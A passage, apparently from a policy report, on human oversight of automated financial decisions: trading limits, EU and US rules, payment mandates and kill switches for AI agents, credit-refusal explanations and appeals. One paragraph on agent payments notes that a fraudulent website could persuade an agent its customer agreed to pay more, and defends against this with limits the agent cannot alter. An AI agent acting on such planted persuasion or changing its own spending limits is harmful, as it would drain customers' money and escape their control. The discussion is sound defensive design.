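The two cases support the first half of the premise. Simple software would have prevented most or all of the damage. People approved the wrong order at Citigroup and had nothing useful to approve at Knight. But someone has to notice when a limit is missing, connect limits to the order system and keep them up to date. Automatic limits at the transaction level therefore depend on good work at the design and audit levels.

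Hard limits also have to be loose enough to allow genuine business. The $4 billion limit that Citigroup has since adopted in London is 69 times the sale the trader intended, and a mistaken basket of $3 billion would pass it. Spread over 349 stocks, that basket would average less than $9 million a stock, well below the new $250 million limit on each one. A separate block on orders that are large compared with a stock's daily trading might catch part of it. For the rest, the firm would need a warning that traders take seriously, probably one line showing the total value instead of 711 lines.

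### The American and European rules

The SEC had made a rule to prevent such errors before Knight's failure. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) sets out Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that trade on an exchange or let customers do so through them. A broker must have controls designed to block orders that would take a customer or the broker above a preset credit or capital limit, orders with the wrong price or size, and duplicate orders. The broker must review whether the controls work at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

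In their reviews, Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this was weaker than certifying that the controls complied. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

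The European Union's technical standard on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, is more detailed. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), firms have duties at all three levels:

- Before using a trading algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market. It must also set limits on the number of instruments, the size of positions and the price, value and number of orders.
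- As orders go out, software must block those with extreme prices, values or volumes, and must limit the number of messages. It must disable a strategy that has repeated itself a set number of times until a designated employee turns it back on.
- While the algorithm is trading, both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor it, with alerts that appear within five seconds.
- Once a year, the firm must validate its algorithms and controls. It must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

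RTS 6 requires human sign-off in one narrow case, when a firm wants to submit an order that its controls have blocked. The risk team must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. The firm may do this only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The reviewer sees very few such orders, has a clear reason to be suspicious and does not work for the trader, so is much more likely to check the order properly than someone who approves thousands.

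European supervisors have recently given firms more guidance on applying these rules. After a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, which were among those where Citigroup's basket was sold, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed firms' controls with national supervisors. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that their practices varied and were not always robust. The briefing is not binding, but it treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

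In ESMA's view, a firm that uses an algorithm to choose the price, quantity or timing of orders is engaged in algorithmic trading and can't claim lighter rules because a trader approves each order. The briefing also suggests that firms consider retesting a system after changing a risk threshold, which might have prompted Citigroup to look again at its 15% limit.

Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* says that firms should take account of signals that can vary unpredictably when they set limits for trading systems that use AI. The law firm notes that the EU AI Act does not currently class trading as high-risk. Article 14's requirement for human oversight therefore does not apply, and oversight of these systems depends mainly on the trading rules.

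In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* covered ten firms that trade with their own money. The FCA found improved self-assessments and validation, but also outdated policies and poor documentation, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025).

### Why reversibility matters more than size

The damage from a runaway system depends on three things. Let *v* be the value of the wrong transactions per minute, *t* the number of minutes before they stop and *u* the share of that value the firm cannot recover. The loss is

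*v* × *t* × *u*

Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute for 14 minutes and lost 3.4% of the total, or $48 million. Its hard blocks reduced the rate of selling, and cancelling the basket limited how long the selling lasted. Neither affected the percentage lost on the shares already sold, because the firm could buy them back only at the market price.

A limit based only on size doesn't account for *u*. Suppose a company sends $5 million to the wrong one of its own accounts. The bank can move the money back the next day, and the company loses perhaps some interest. If a customer sends $5,000 to a fraudster who withdraws it within minutes, all $5,000 is probably gone. A rule that holds every payment above $10,000 would delay the company's transfer but let the payment to the fraudster through.

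Lending decisions are usually easier to reverse than trades. If a lender wrongly gives a customer a $20,000 credit limit, it can reduce the limit as soon as it notices, and it can lose only what the customer has already borrowed. This is one reason the lender with a million applications can rely more on audits than a trading firm can.

Firms can also make transactions easier to reverse. A bank could hold a customer's first payment to any recipient for four hours, during which the customer can cancel it. An alert that arrives after an hour would then leave time to cancel, whereas it would be too late to stop an instant payment. The hold also delays payments to honest recipients, so the bank might apply it only to recipients that nobody in its records has paid before.

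Exchanges can cancel some completed trades. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have a policy on cancelling orders and transactions, and arrangements for managing volatility and suspending a member's access. But exchanges cannot cancel trades freely, because a buyer or seller who loses the trade may have done nothing wrong and may already have relied on it.

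### Payment mandates for AI agents

Few firms in the British survey gave AI agents much freedom to act, so the best evidence on how to limit agents still comes from trading.

A customer whose agent shops or pays bills could approve each payment, but someone who gets 20 requests a week will probably start approving them without reading them, much as the Citigroup trader clicked through the warnings. The alternative is a *mandate*, in which the customer sets the rules in advance. For example, the agent may spend up to $150 a week at two named supermarkets until the end of March. Software checks each payment against these rules and either blocks any payment that breaks them or refers it to the customer. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a customer either approve a particular purchase or sign instructions beforehand that include a price limit.

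With a mandate, the customer works at the design level by choosing parameters and leaves individual payments to software. This limits how much the agent can lose but does not improve its choices, so an agent could buy the wrong groceries every week and still stay within its $150 limit.

A limit on total spending matters more than a limit on each payment. If the mandate allowed $150 per payment with no weekly total, an agent stuck in a loop could make 40 payments and spend $6,000. Each transaction would look normal, and the failure would resemble Knight's on a smaller scale.

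The agent also must not be able to alter the software that enforces the limit. A fraudulent website might persuade an agent that its customer has agreed to pay more, but the agent still can't exceed the limit if the customer's bank enforces it and accepts changes only from the customer.

Banks will also receive payment instructions from agents that other companies built and the banks cannot inspect. Brokers already face this problem with clients who trade through their systems. Under RTS 6, a client's orders must always pass through controls that the broker sets, even if the client has its own controls, and only the broker may change the limits. A bank could set its own limits on outside agents in the same way. Such limits, like the output floor on banks' capital models, work even if nobody knows whether the model behind them is sound.

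A bank needs its own limits because customers' mandates do not protect it from a fault in an agent that many of them use. If 100,000 customers use the same agent and each lets it spend up to $150 a week, one fault could misdirect $15 million in a week without breaking any mandate. Each customer would see only one odd payment, but the bank could see them all and could cap the total that any one agent sends to a recipient it has not paid before.

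### When a kill switch stops payments

If the limits fail, a bank may have to shut an agent down. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion of this among members from banks, technology companies and universities. Some asked whether using a kill switch on a faulty system might disrupt critical services, for instance by also stopping payments across the financial system. Members also thought agents might act too fast for existing kill switches and procedures for alerting managers. One group suggested that firms set circuit breakers in advance for certain high-risk uses. These are members' views, not the Bank's policy.

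If agents act too fast for people to respond, software should stop them automatically. But if a shutdown can itself do serious harm, automatic shutdowns are dangerous, because a false alarm can do the same harm.

Suppose a bank's agent handles 500,000 payments a day and a fault misdirects 200 of them. Turning the agent off would stop those 200 but also the 499,800 correct ones, including wages, rent and money due that day for a house purchase. A late payment can be as hard to undo as a wrong one, because sending the money the next day does not help a buyer who has already lost the house.

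A bank can reduce this conflict with several narrow switches. It might block only payments to new recipients, or only payments from one version of the agent, and let the rest continue. This requires recording the agent and the customer's mandate behind each payment. RTS 6 similarly requires a trading firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order, so that it can cancel some orders without cancelling all.

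RTS 6 also requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and to have another way to manage its remaining orders and positions. They must test these plans every year. Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect a faulty system, so they kept trying to repair the router while it was losing an average of about $10 million a minute.

A bank would need another way to send urgent payments while the agent is off. Staff could not do it alone, because 500,000 payments at one minute each would take more than 8,000 hours. Most payments would have to go through simpler software, which the bank would have to maintain and test even if it went unused for years.

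## What the person affected by a decision is owed

Automatic limits can stop a ruinous payment, but they don't help someone whose credit card application a lender wrongly rejects. The second half of the fifth premise is that firms can give such people what they are owed without having a person approve every decision.

Suppose the lender with a million applications has fixed most of its model's shared faults. Auditors now find that only 0.4% of decisions are wrong and customers repay about as often as the model predicts. The model then rejects a man who has never missed a payment, because a credit bureau mistakenly gave his report an unpaid loan belonging to another man with the same name.

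The model is working as intended, since people with an unpaid loan are more likely to default on the next one. A random audit of 5,900 files has only a 0.59% chance of including the man's file. Both an auditor who read it and a reviewer signing off the refusal would see the same unpaid loan that the model used.

### Four claims

A person who is refused a loan could claim that the lender owes them a correct decision, a reason, a chance to contest the decision, or a decision by a human. A lender can meet one of these claims without meeting another. For example, it could tell the person exactly why it refused them but ignore their reply, or have an employee confirm the refusal without giving a reason.

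No lender can promise everyone a correct decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes a decision that matches what the applicant would actually do from one that matches what accurate data about the applicant support. The man's refusal fails even the second, easier test, because the lender's own policy would have approved him if it had used accurate data.

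An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan can reasonably expect the lender to have taken care beforehand and to correct the error once it learns of it. Design review and audits provide that care. They also reduce the average applicant's risk of a wrong decision from 4% to 0.4%, but this reduction doesn't help someone who has already been wrongly refused.

| Claim | What design review and audits can do | What the lender must still do for each person |
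|---|---|---|
| A correct decision | Make errors rarer | Correct the errors that remain |
| A reason | Build and test software that gives accurate reasons | Send each refused applicant the reasons |
| A chance to contest | Create a way to submit evidence, and check that it works | Consider the evidence |
| A decision by a human | Nothing | Have a person decide |

Software can send the reasons for a decision. It can also handle some challenges, for example by rescoring an application after the credit bureau corrects a report. A lender needs a person mainly when the evidence doesn't fit any field in the model, or when applicants have a right to a human decision.

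### Adverse-action notices in the United States

When American lenders refuse credit, which the law calls an adverse action, they must give reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, the reasons must be specific and must be the main ones behind the decision. A lender can't just tell applicants that their score was too low. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau and explain that the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes.

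These rules could solve the man's problem without anyone at the lender reading his file. The notice mentions an unpaid loan, so he gets the report and tells the bureau that the loan isn't his. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. He then applies again, and the same model approves him. But he has to do much of the work himself, and neither law requires the lender to reconsider his original application.

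A specific reason would also help the woman whose bank did not report her credit limit. If the notice says she is using too much of her available credit, she can tell something is wrong because she knows she is using only 18%.

Applicants have less protection for some kinds of data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses someone after checking their rental history. The person's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. The dispute process is designed mainly for records from credit bureaus and similar companies, so it may not cover one that came directly from a landlord.

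According to ABA Banking Journal, the CFPB said in 2022 that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its technology is too complicated to understand. The agency withdrew this guidance in May 2025, but Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the statutory duty remains. They add that Colorado will require explanations of consequential automated decisions from January 2027. In comments to House Democrats, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) argues that specific reasons matter more with complex algorithms, because applicants may not expect data from outside their application or credit file to count against them.

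On 23 November 2026, Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said that the OCC's new AI framework ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It also objected that the framework leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. In a report published the week before, the group had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

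The law already meets much of the demand for explanations, because lenders' duty to give reasons applies whether or not they use AI. So one possible answer to Better Markets is that the OCC's examiners can check banks' notices even if the framework doesn't mention them. Two months before the criticism, Harker (2026) made a broader argument of this kind in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*: examiners already have some tools to ensure that banks' AI systems operate safely. But examiners may not use a tool that their instructions leave out, especially after another agency has withdrawn its guidance on the subject.

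Examiners could test the notices in bulk by taking 500 refused applications, improving the factors listed in the notices and having the bank score the files again. If the scores barely change, the notices give the wrong reasons. This test is done at the audit level, but it protects each applicant's claim to a reason.

### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In its SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, treated this right as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

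Despite the ban, a firm may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. In each case the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For a lender that qualifies for an exception, Article 22 therefore works much like a right of appeal, with a human getting involved after the automated decision if the applicant asks.

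The SCHUFA case was about who makes the decision when a lender buys a credit bureau's scores. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for its data about her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

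The EU court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The EU court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, Article 22 still covers the score when a loan officer makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

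A second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), was about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information, including a score, showing that her credit standing was very good, which was of little use for challenging the refusal.

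The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For the man with the wrong credit report, that could be one sentence: "Without the unpaid loan, we would have approved you."

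A firm that regards part of the explanation as a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude trade secrets from disclosure to the person.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*. It gives consumers a right to human intervention in automated credit assessments. Guillem Izquierdo explains in *Los derechos del consumidor* that this right consists of a clear explanation, a chance to give one's point of view, and a review of the assessment and its result. A lender can therefore still let the model decide first, and the review does not guarantee the consumer a loan.

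The directive also covers more decisions than Article 22. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the directive applies whenever an assessment involves automated processing. A lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the model's recommendations.

Lenders may struggle to give useful explanations. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the German internet and society research institute HIIG, reports on interviews about how banks in Germany make loans. Applicants often had little idea why a bank had refused them. Employees often knew too little about the automated system, and some weren't sure whether it used AI or fixed rules. Even if these employees listen to an applicant, they can't say what the applicant needs to disprove.

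Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but relaxed this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms may now make significant decisions automatically even if none of the three exceptions applies, unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The difference may be small for someone refused a credit card, because the lender must still provide information about the decision, let the applicant respond to it and contest it, and offer human intervention. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a lender should not be able to avoid these duties by having a reviewer routinely click to approve it.

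### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Even an accurate explanation may not help an applicant show that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish *recourse* (changing something about yourself to get a better result) from *contestability* (showing that the original result was a mistake). For the man whose credit report wrongly included a stranger's loan, recourse would mean paying off that loan. Most research on explaining AI decisions has focused on recourse.

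Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three common types of explanation can reveal only that a model makes mistakes somewhere among cases similar to the applicant's. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This suggests a fault in the model, but the decision to refuse this applicant may still be right. The researchers also identify three kinds of evidence that give better grounds for reversing a decision.

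The man has the simplest kind of evidence against the decision, proof that the data were wrong. Applicants can use such proof only if they know what data the lender had, so Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to disclose the data and let applicants try a limited number of corrected values in the model. If the corrected values lead to an approval, the lender can maintain the refusal only by doubting its own model. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) makes a related case for people with short credit histories, because models that assess them from alternative data may make mistakes.

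An applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model did not use. An adviser at a German bank told HIIG's researchers about parents on parental leave who the adviser had assumed could not get a mortgage. A caseworker told the adviser to process the application manually. The parents' income on file could be accurate and still misleading, because it was likely to rise when they went back to work.

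The third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally accurate models. Suppose the lender's developers could have built 100 models that were equally accurate overall, and 30 of them would approve an applicant while 70 would refuse. Then 70 of the models are wrong if the applicant's data support approval, and 30 are wrong if the data support refusal. A lender that picked one of the models at random therefore had at least a 30% chance of getting this case wrong. In general, if a share *a* of the models would approve, the chance of an error is at least the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*.

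Disagreement between models is a weaker reason to reverse a refusal than a mistake in the data. It shows that the refusal is uncertain without showing that it is wrong, and applicants close to any cut-off will often get different answers from different models. A lender could instead use the disagreement to choose which refusals to send to a reviewer.

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training many models, opening a model to queries and answering every submission could be expensive and expose company secrets. Applicants might also use the queries to learn which false answers would get them approved. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender and the applicant both want an accurate decision, though they note that many real disputes are adversarial.

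### The dispute over a right to a human decision

All of these remedies allow a model to make the original decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examines several justifications for letting people insist on a human instead, including accuracy and people's interests in taking part in a decision and receiving reasons, and concludes that none supports a general right. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. With a well-calibrated credit model, for example, about 85% of the people given an 85% chance of repaying do repay.

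Huq writes mainly about decisions by public authorities, and the man's refusal shows a problem with applying the idea to credit. One mistaken file has almost no effect on how well a model is calibrated, so the man could receive a well-calibrated decision and still have good reason to complain. A right to a human decision wouldn't have helped him either, if the human had read the same credit report. He needs someone to consider evidence that isn't in the file.

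Other scholars defend human decisions for reasons other than accuracy. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. A machine never faces such judgement. The argument is strong for keeping human juries, whose members could one day be defendants. It is less convincing for credit card applications, because a loan officer applies a company's policy and a refusal is not a punishment.

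Credit scoring treats an applicant as a member of a group, in that it predicts how one person will behave from how similar people behaved. Someone might object to this too, but loan officers also generalise from past customers, usually from far fewer of them. Unlike a fixed model, an officer can respond to a fact that nobody anticipated, such as the end of parental leave. That is a good reason to let applicants with such facts reach a person, though most applications contain none.

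A general right to a human decision would also leave some applicants worse off. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, some of the professionals' overrides restored a bias that the designers had removed from the model.

### Appeals as a middle course

Appeals let reviewers spend their time on cases where someone thinks there has been a mistake. I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues proposed this approach for medicine in *How AI Can Learn from the Law* (2023).

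The lender's original model, for example, gets 40,000 decisions wrong, and the lender refuses 300,000 people in total. Suppose half of the wrong decisions are refusals, and 15% of the wrongly refused appeal, compared with 4% of the other refused applicants, who have less to complain about.

| | Wrongly refused | Correctly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20,000 | 280,000 |
| Appeals | 3,000 | 11,200 |
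| Refusals reversed | 2,400 | 560 |

About 21% of the appeals would be justified, compared with an error rate of 4% among all applications. The last row assumes that reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals they see, because applicants bring evidence, and 5% of the correct ones. At half an hour per appeal, the work would take about four full-time reviewers, compared with the 100 in the earlier example, who signed off every decision and added more errors than they removed.

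But 17,000 of the 20,000 wrongly refused people never appeal, and reviewers reject the appeals of another 600. Some people don't know they have a case, and others lack the time or expect to lose. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

Appeals can also make outcomes less equal, even when the model treats two groups equally. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each group, and 20% of those refused in one group appeal but only 5% in the other. If reviewers reverse 80% of the refusals appealed, they help 160 people in the first group and 40 in the second.

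The lender can reduce this problem by finding the cause of each error. If the woman with the missing credit limit wins her appeal, the lender can search its log for everyone else whose limit was missing and score them again. It could then correct thousands of refusals after one complaint, including those of people who never complained. The lender should also check a random sample of unappealed refusals against outside records to estimate how many errors appeals miss.

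This won't help everyone. The unpaid loan is on only one man's report, so if he doesn't notice it, probably nobody will. A clear notice is part of the appeal system, because people can't contest a mistake they don't know about.

The reviewer also needs new information and a willingness to use it. A second doctor at Cigna upheld the refusal to pay for Nick van Terheyden's blood test, and only an outside doctor reversed it. Lenders could have a different team handle appeals and judge it by whether its decisions are right, rather than by how many refusals it upholds.

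Appeals work badly when a delay does lasting harm. Someone who gets a credit card three weeks late has lost little, but a family whose mortgage approval comes three weeks late may have lost the house. For urgent decisions, a lender has good reason to have a person check refusals before they take effect, or at least to decide appeals the same day. For most card applications, accurate reasons and a working appeal can give applicants what they are owed without a person signing off on every decision.

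### Who takes responsibility

People sometimes want a human to make a decision so that someone is responsible for it. But the person who signs off may have little control over the result. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. A crumple zone protects the driver, whereas an operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure protects the system and the company behind it.

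If a reviewer approves a wrong refusal because the screen doesn't show the missing credit limit, the lender might blame the reviewer for carelessness and leave the model unfixed. A credit risk expert told HIIG's researchers that humans make the final decision, but the researchers also found that many employees lacked the information to question the system.

Since 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to name a senior manager responsible for each of their main areas of business and control. If a bank breaks a rule in one of these areas, regulators can take action against the responsible manager, but only if they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB over its botched move to a new computer system in 2018.

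Unlike a reviewer, a senior manager can delay a launch, hire validators or give reviewers better information. The PRA's statement on model risk therefore makes a named senior manager responsible for the bank's whole framework. In the United States, NJTODAY.NEWS reported that Phillip Basil of Better Markets criticised the OCC's framework for leaving out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks.

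Naming a manager also has limits. The manager may collect paperwork to prove that the steps were reasonable, much as Knight Capital's chief executive signed a certificate without noticing what was missing from it. And fining a manager does not correct anyone's credit report.

Responsibility can still be divided according to what each person could change. If an applicant sends in a card statement and the reviewer ignores it, the reviewer is at fault. If the lender never gave the reviewer a way to see the statement, the manager who approved the process is at fault.

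## How supervisors divide their effort among the levels

Supervisors, like lenders, must decide how to divide their staff among the levels of oversight, but on a larger scale. The best division depends on what oversight at each level costs and what it reveals, and both vary by type of decision.

### The cost of each level

Sign-off costs about the same for every application. At $10 a review, the lender with a million applications pays $10 million a year. Design review is mostly a fixed cost. Five validators at $200,000 each cost $1 million, or $1 per application. Auditing 5,900 files costs about $177,000, or 18 cents per application, if each file takes half an hour at the reviewers' hourly rate. With ten million applications, design review would cost 10 cents per application, but sign-off would still cost $10.

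A supervisor should care more about the cost of each error removed. If good reviewers catch half of the model's 40,000 errors and wrongly reverse only 1% of its correct decisions, they remove 20,000 errors and add 9,600. The net reduction costs about $960 per error.

Suppose the validators find half of the errors that come from shared faults. If shared faults cause half of all errors, the validators remove 10,000 errors at a cost of $100 each. If shared faults cause only 5%, they remove 1,000 at $1,000 each, which is slightly worse value than sign-off. On these assumptions, design review is better value than sign-off when shared faults cause more than about 5% of errors.

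The earlier example also assumed that the missing credit limit alone caused 10% of the errors. Lenders don't usually publish how many of their errors share a cause, but an audit that sorts errors by cause would show this. A supervisor that is unsure where to put its effort could start by asking lenders for that breakdown.

| | People reviewing transactions | Automatic limits on transactions | Design | Audit |
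|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per decision | High at any volume | Very low once built | Falls as volume rises | Falls as volume rises |
| Delay before finding a fault | None, if the reviewer notices it | A fraction of a second | None, if someone thinks of the test before launch | Days to years |
| Errors it catches | Isolated errors, if the reviewer has other information | Transactions that are too large, too many or duplicated | Shared faults that someone thought to test for | Shared faults common enough to affect a sample or the outcomes |
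| How a firm can game it | Signing without reading | Splitting transactions to stay under the limit | Shaping what the approver sees | Aiming for the threshold or choosing the data |
| Harm before correction | None to that customer | Up to the limit | None from faults found before launch | Everything since the fault began |

### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

A supervisor can require precautions before anything goes wrong, or the law can make firms pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when firms know more than the regulator about their risks, and it saves administrative costs because nobody has to go to court unless harm occurs. Requiring precautions works better when a firm could not afford to pay for all the harm it might do, or when its victims are unlikely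 to sue.

Refused applicants are unlikely to sue. Suppose a fault causes a lender to wrongly refuse 4,000 people, costing them $200 each, or $800,000 in total. If one in 50 wins compensation, the lender pays $16,000. Liability alone would not give it enough reason to spend $50,000 looking for the fault, although the search would be well worth the money. The lender also loses the profit it would have made on these customers, but it can't easily see that loss.

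Trading firms may be unable to pay for the losses they cause. If a firm with $400 million in capital runs a program that has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in losses, the expected loss is $20 million. But the firm can lose only its $400 million, so its own expected loss is $4 million and it will take too little care.

By contrast, a lender that keeps its loans bears most of the cost of bad default predictions, and it knows its customers better than any examiner. Shavell's conditions therefore suggest that supervisors of consumer lending should spend less time checking how well a model predicts defaults and more time checking whom the lender refuses. Supervision of bank capital is an exception, because depositors and the public may bear losses that exceed a bank's capital.

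Rules set in advance can apply at any level. European trading rules, for example, require a hard block at the level of individual orders, while the duty to validate a model applies at the design level. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) distinguishes rules by whether they control a firm's technology, its management or its results.

A technology rule prescribes a particular device or method. It works well when one solution suits nearly every firm, so a hard block on oversized orders is a good candidate. A results rule sets a target and lets the firm decide how to meet it. The regulator must be able to measure the result, which is possible for default predictions but mostly not for loans that were wrongly refused.

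Management rules require a firm to analyse its own risks, plan how to control them and follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think these rules are most useful when firms differ greatly and results are hard to measure. Guidance on model risk mostly takes this approach. The weakness of the approach is that a firm can produce a good plan without doing much about the risk, so the regulator still has to check. Knight Capital reviewed its controls every year without asking what would happen if its router malfunctioned.

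### Four kinds of decision

Oversight at the design and audit levels makes more sense when decision volume is high, because the fixed costs are spread over more decisions. It also makes more sense when errors are shared across decisions, whereas isolated errors are a reason to review single cases.

High stakes can justify human sign-off. If a review costs *c* and lowers the chance of a wrong decision by *d*, and a wrong decision costs *L*, the review is worth paying for only if

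*d* × *L* > *c*

A $10 review that lowers the chance of error by one percentage point is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $1,000. If wrongly approving a $50 million corporate loan would lose the bank $20 million, a review that lowers the chance of that error by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $20,000, enough to pay for a good deal of an experienced officer's time.

Irreversible decisions need a check before they take effect. Software can do this if a rule can describe the danger; otherwise a person may have to.

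| | Volume | Cost of one error | Can the firm undo it? | Typical errors | Where most oversight should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud block | Millions of payments a day | Usually small | Usually within minutes | Mostly shared | Audit |
| Consumer loan | Up to a million a year | Moderate | Usually, if someone notices | Mixed | Design and audit, with appeals |
| Large corporate loan | Hundreds a year | Very large | Rarely | Mostly isolated | Human sign-off |
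| Trading algorithm | Thousands of orders a minute | Small alone, ruinous together | Rarely | Mostly shared | Automatic limits and design |

A card-fraud model has to decide while the customer is at the till, so staff cannot approve each payment. But customers can review the payments it blocks. If the model blocks 10,000 payments a day and 8,000 are legitimate, most of the customers wrongly blocked will confirm their payment by text message and try again. The bank then learns of thousands of errors a day without staff having to review them. It learns of missed fraud later, usually after a customer sees it on a statement.

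Closing an account on suspicion of money laundering is different, even if similar software flags the account. The customer may be unable to pay rent or receive wages, and the law may forbid the bank to explain. A person should review that decision before it takes effect, using evidence beyond the model's alert.

In consumer lending, some errors are shared across many applicants and others affect only one. Design review and audits can deal with the shared errors, and appeals can correct some of the individual ones. Supervisors should also test whether appeals work, because only an appeal is likely to help someone whose credit report contains another person's debt.

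The case for human sign-off is strongest for large corporate loans. A bank that makes 400 such loans a year, each with a 0.4% risk of default, expects fewer than two defaults, which is far too few to tell whether its model is accurate. Five validators would cost $2,500 per loan. A loan officer can meet the company's managers and read its contracts, and much of what the officer learns will never be in a database. The approver should not earn a bonus for making the loan, since the car underwriters who competed for business took on risks that the machine avoided. If the bank also uses the model to calculate its capital, the supervisor still has to review the model.

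People overseeing a trading algorithm are most useful before it starts trading, when they choose its automatic limits and test it. Human approval is practical for a new strategy or for the rare blocked order that a firm still wants to submit.

### What firms have asked for

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, one for the largest international banks, one for other British banks and one for insurers. According to the Bank's summary, participants saw agentic AI as a challenge to the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to focus more on testing, monitoring and setting guardrails around the outcomes of whole AI systems. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

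Several participants also said that their usual way of validating models would not be sustainable as generative and agentic AI spread. They doubted that firms could keep relying on an understanding of how a model turns inputs into outputs. This is an argument against part of traditional design review as well as against sign-off, and it is stronger for a large language model than for a credit score. Blattner and colleagues' experiment suggests that a regulator with a clear concern can learn a lot from a few well-chosen variables, even when the model is complex.

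Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium discussed human oversight again in February 2026. According to the minutes, one member thought that errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather than its outputs. This differs from the roundtables' emphasis on outcomes. If an agent reads an application, fetches a credit report and estimates what the applicant can afford, its final answer won't show which step went wrong, but a record of each step might.

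Members also noted that different models can fail together if they depend on the same services. A bank's own validators would find this hard to see, but a supervisor could find it by asking every bank which services it depends on.

Many of these speakers work for firms that would benefit from employing fewer reviewers. The consortium's members that day included people from HSBC, Lloyds, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, who spoke for themselves, not their employers. Others worked for Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which sell AI services to banks, and for Holistic AI, which sells tools for testing and governing AI and could gain from a shift towards audits. Loan officers and their unions have the opposite interest. The list of members includes academics but no loan officers or union representatives.

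These interests don't make the argument wrong, and the lending studies support much of it. But a supervisor can ask a firm what it will do with the savings. In the example, a lender that ends sign-off saves $10 million a year, and design review and a decent audit cost less than $1.2 million. If the lender plans to spend nothing extra on either, it is reducing its oversight rather than moving it to other levels.

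### What supervisors have proposed

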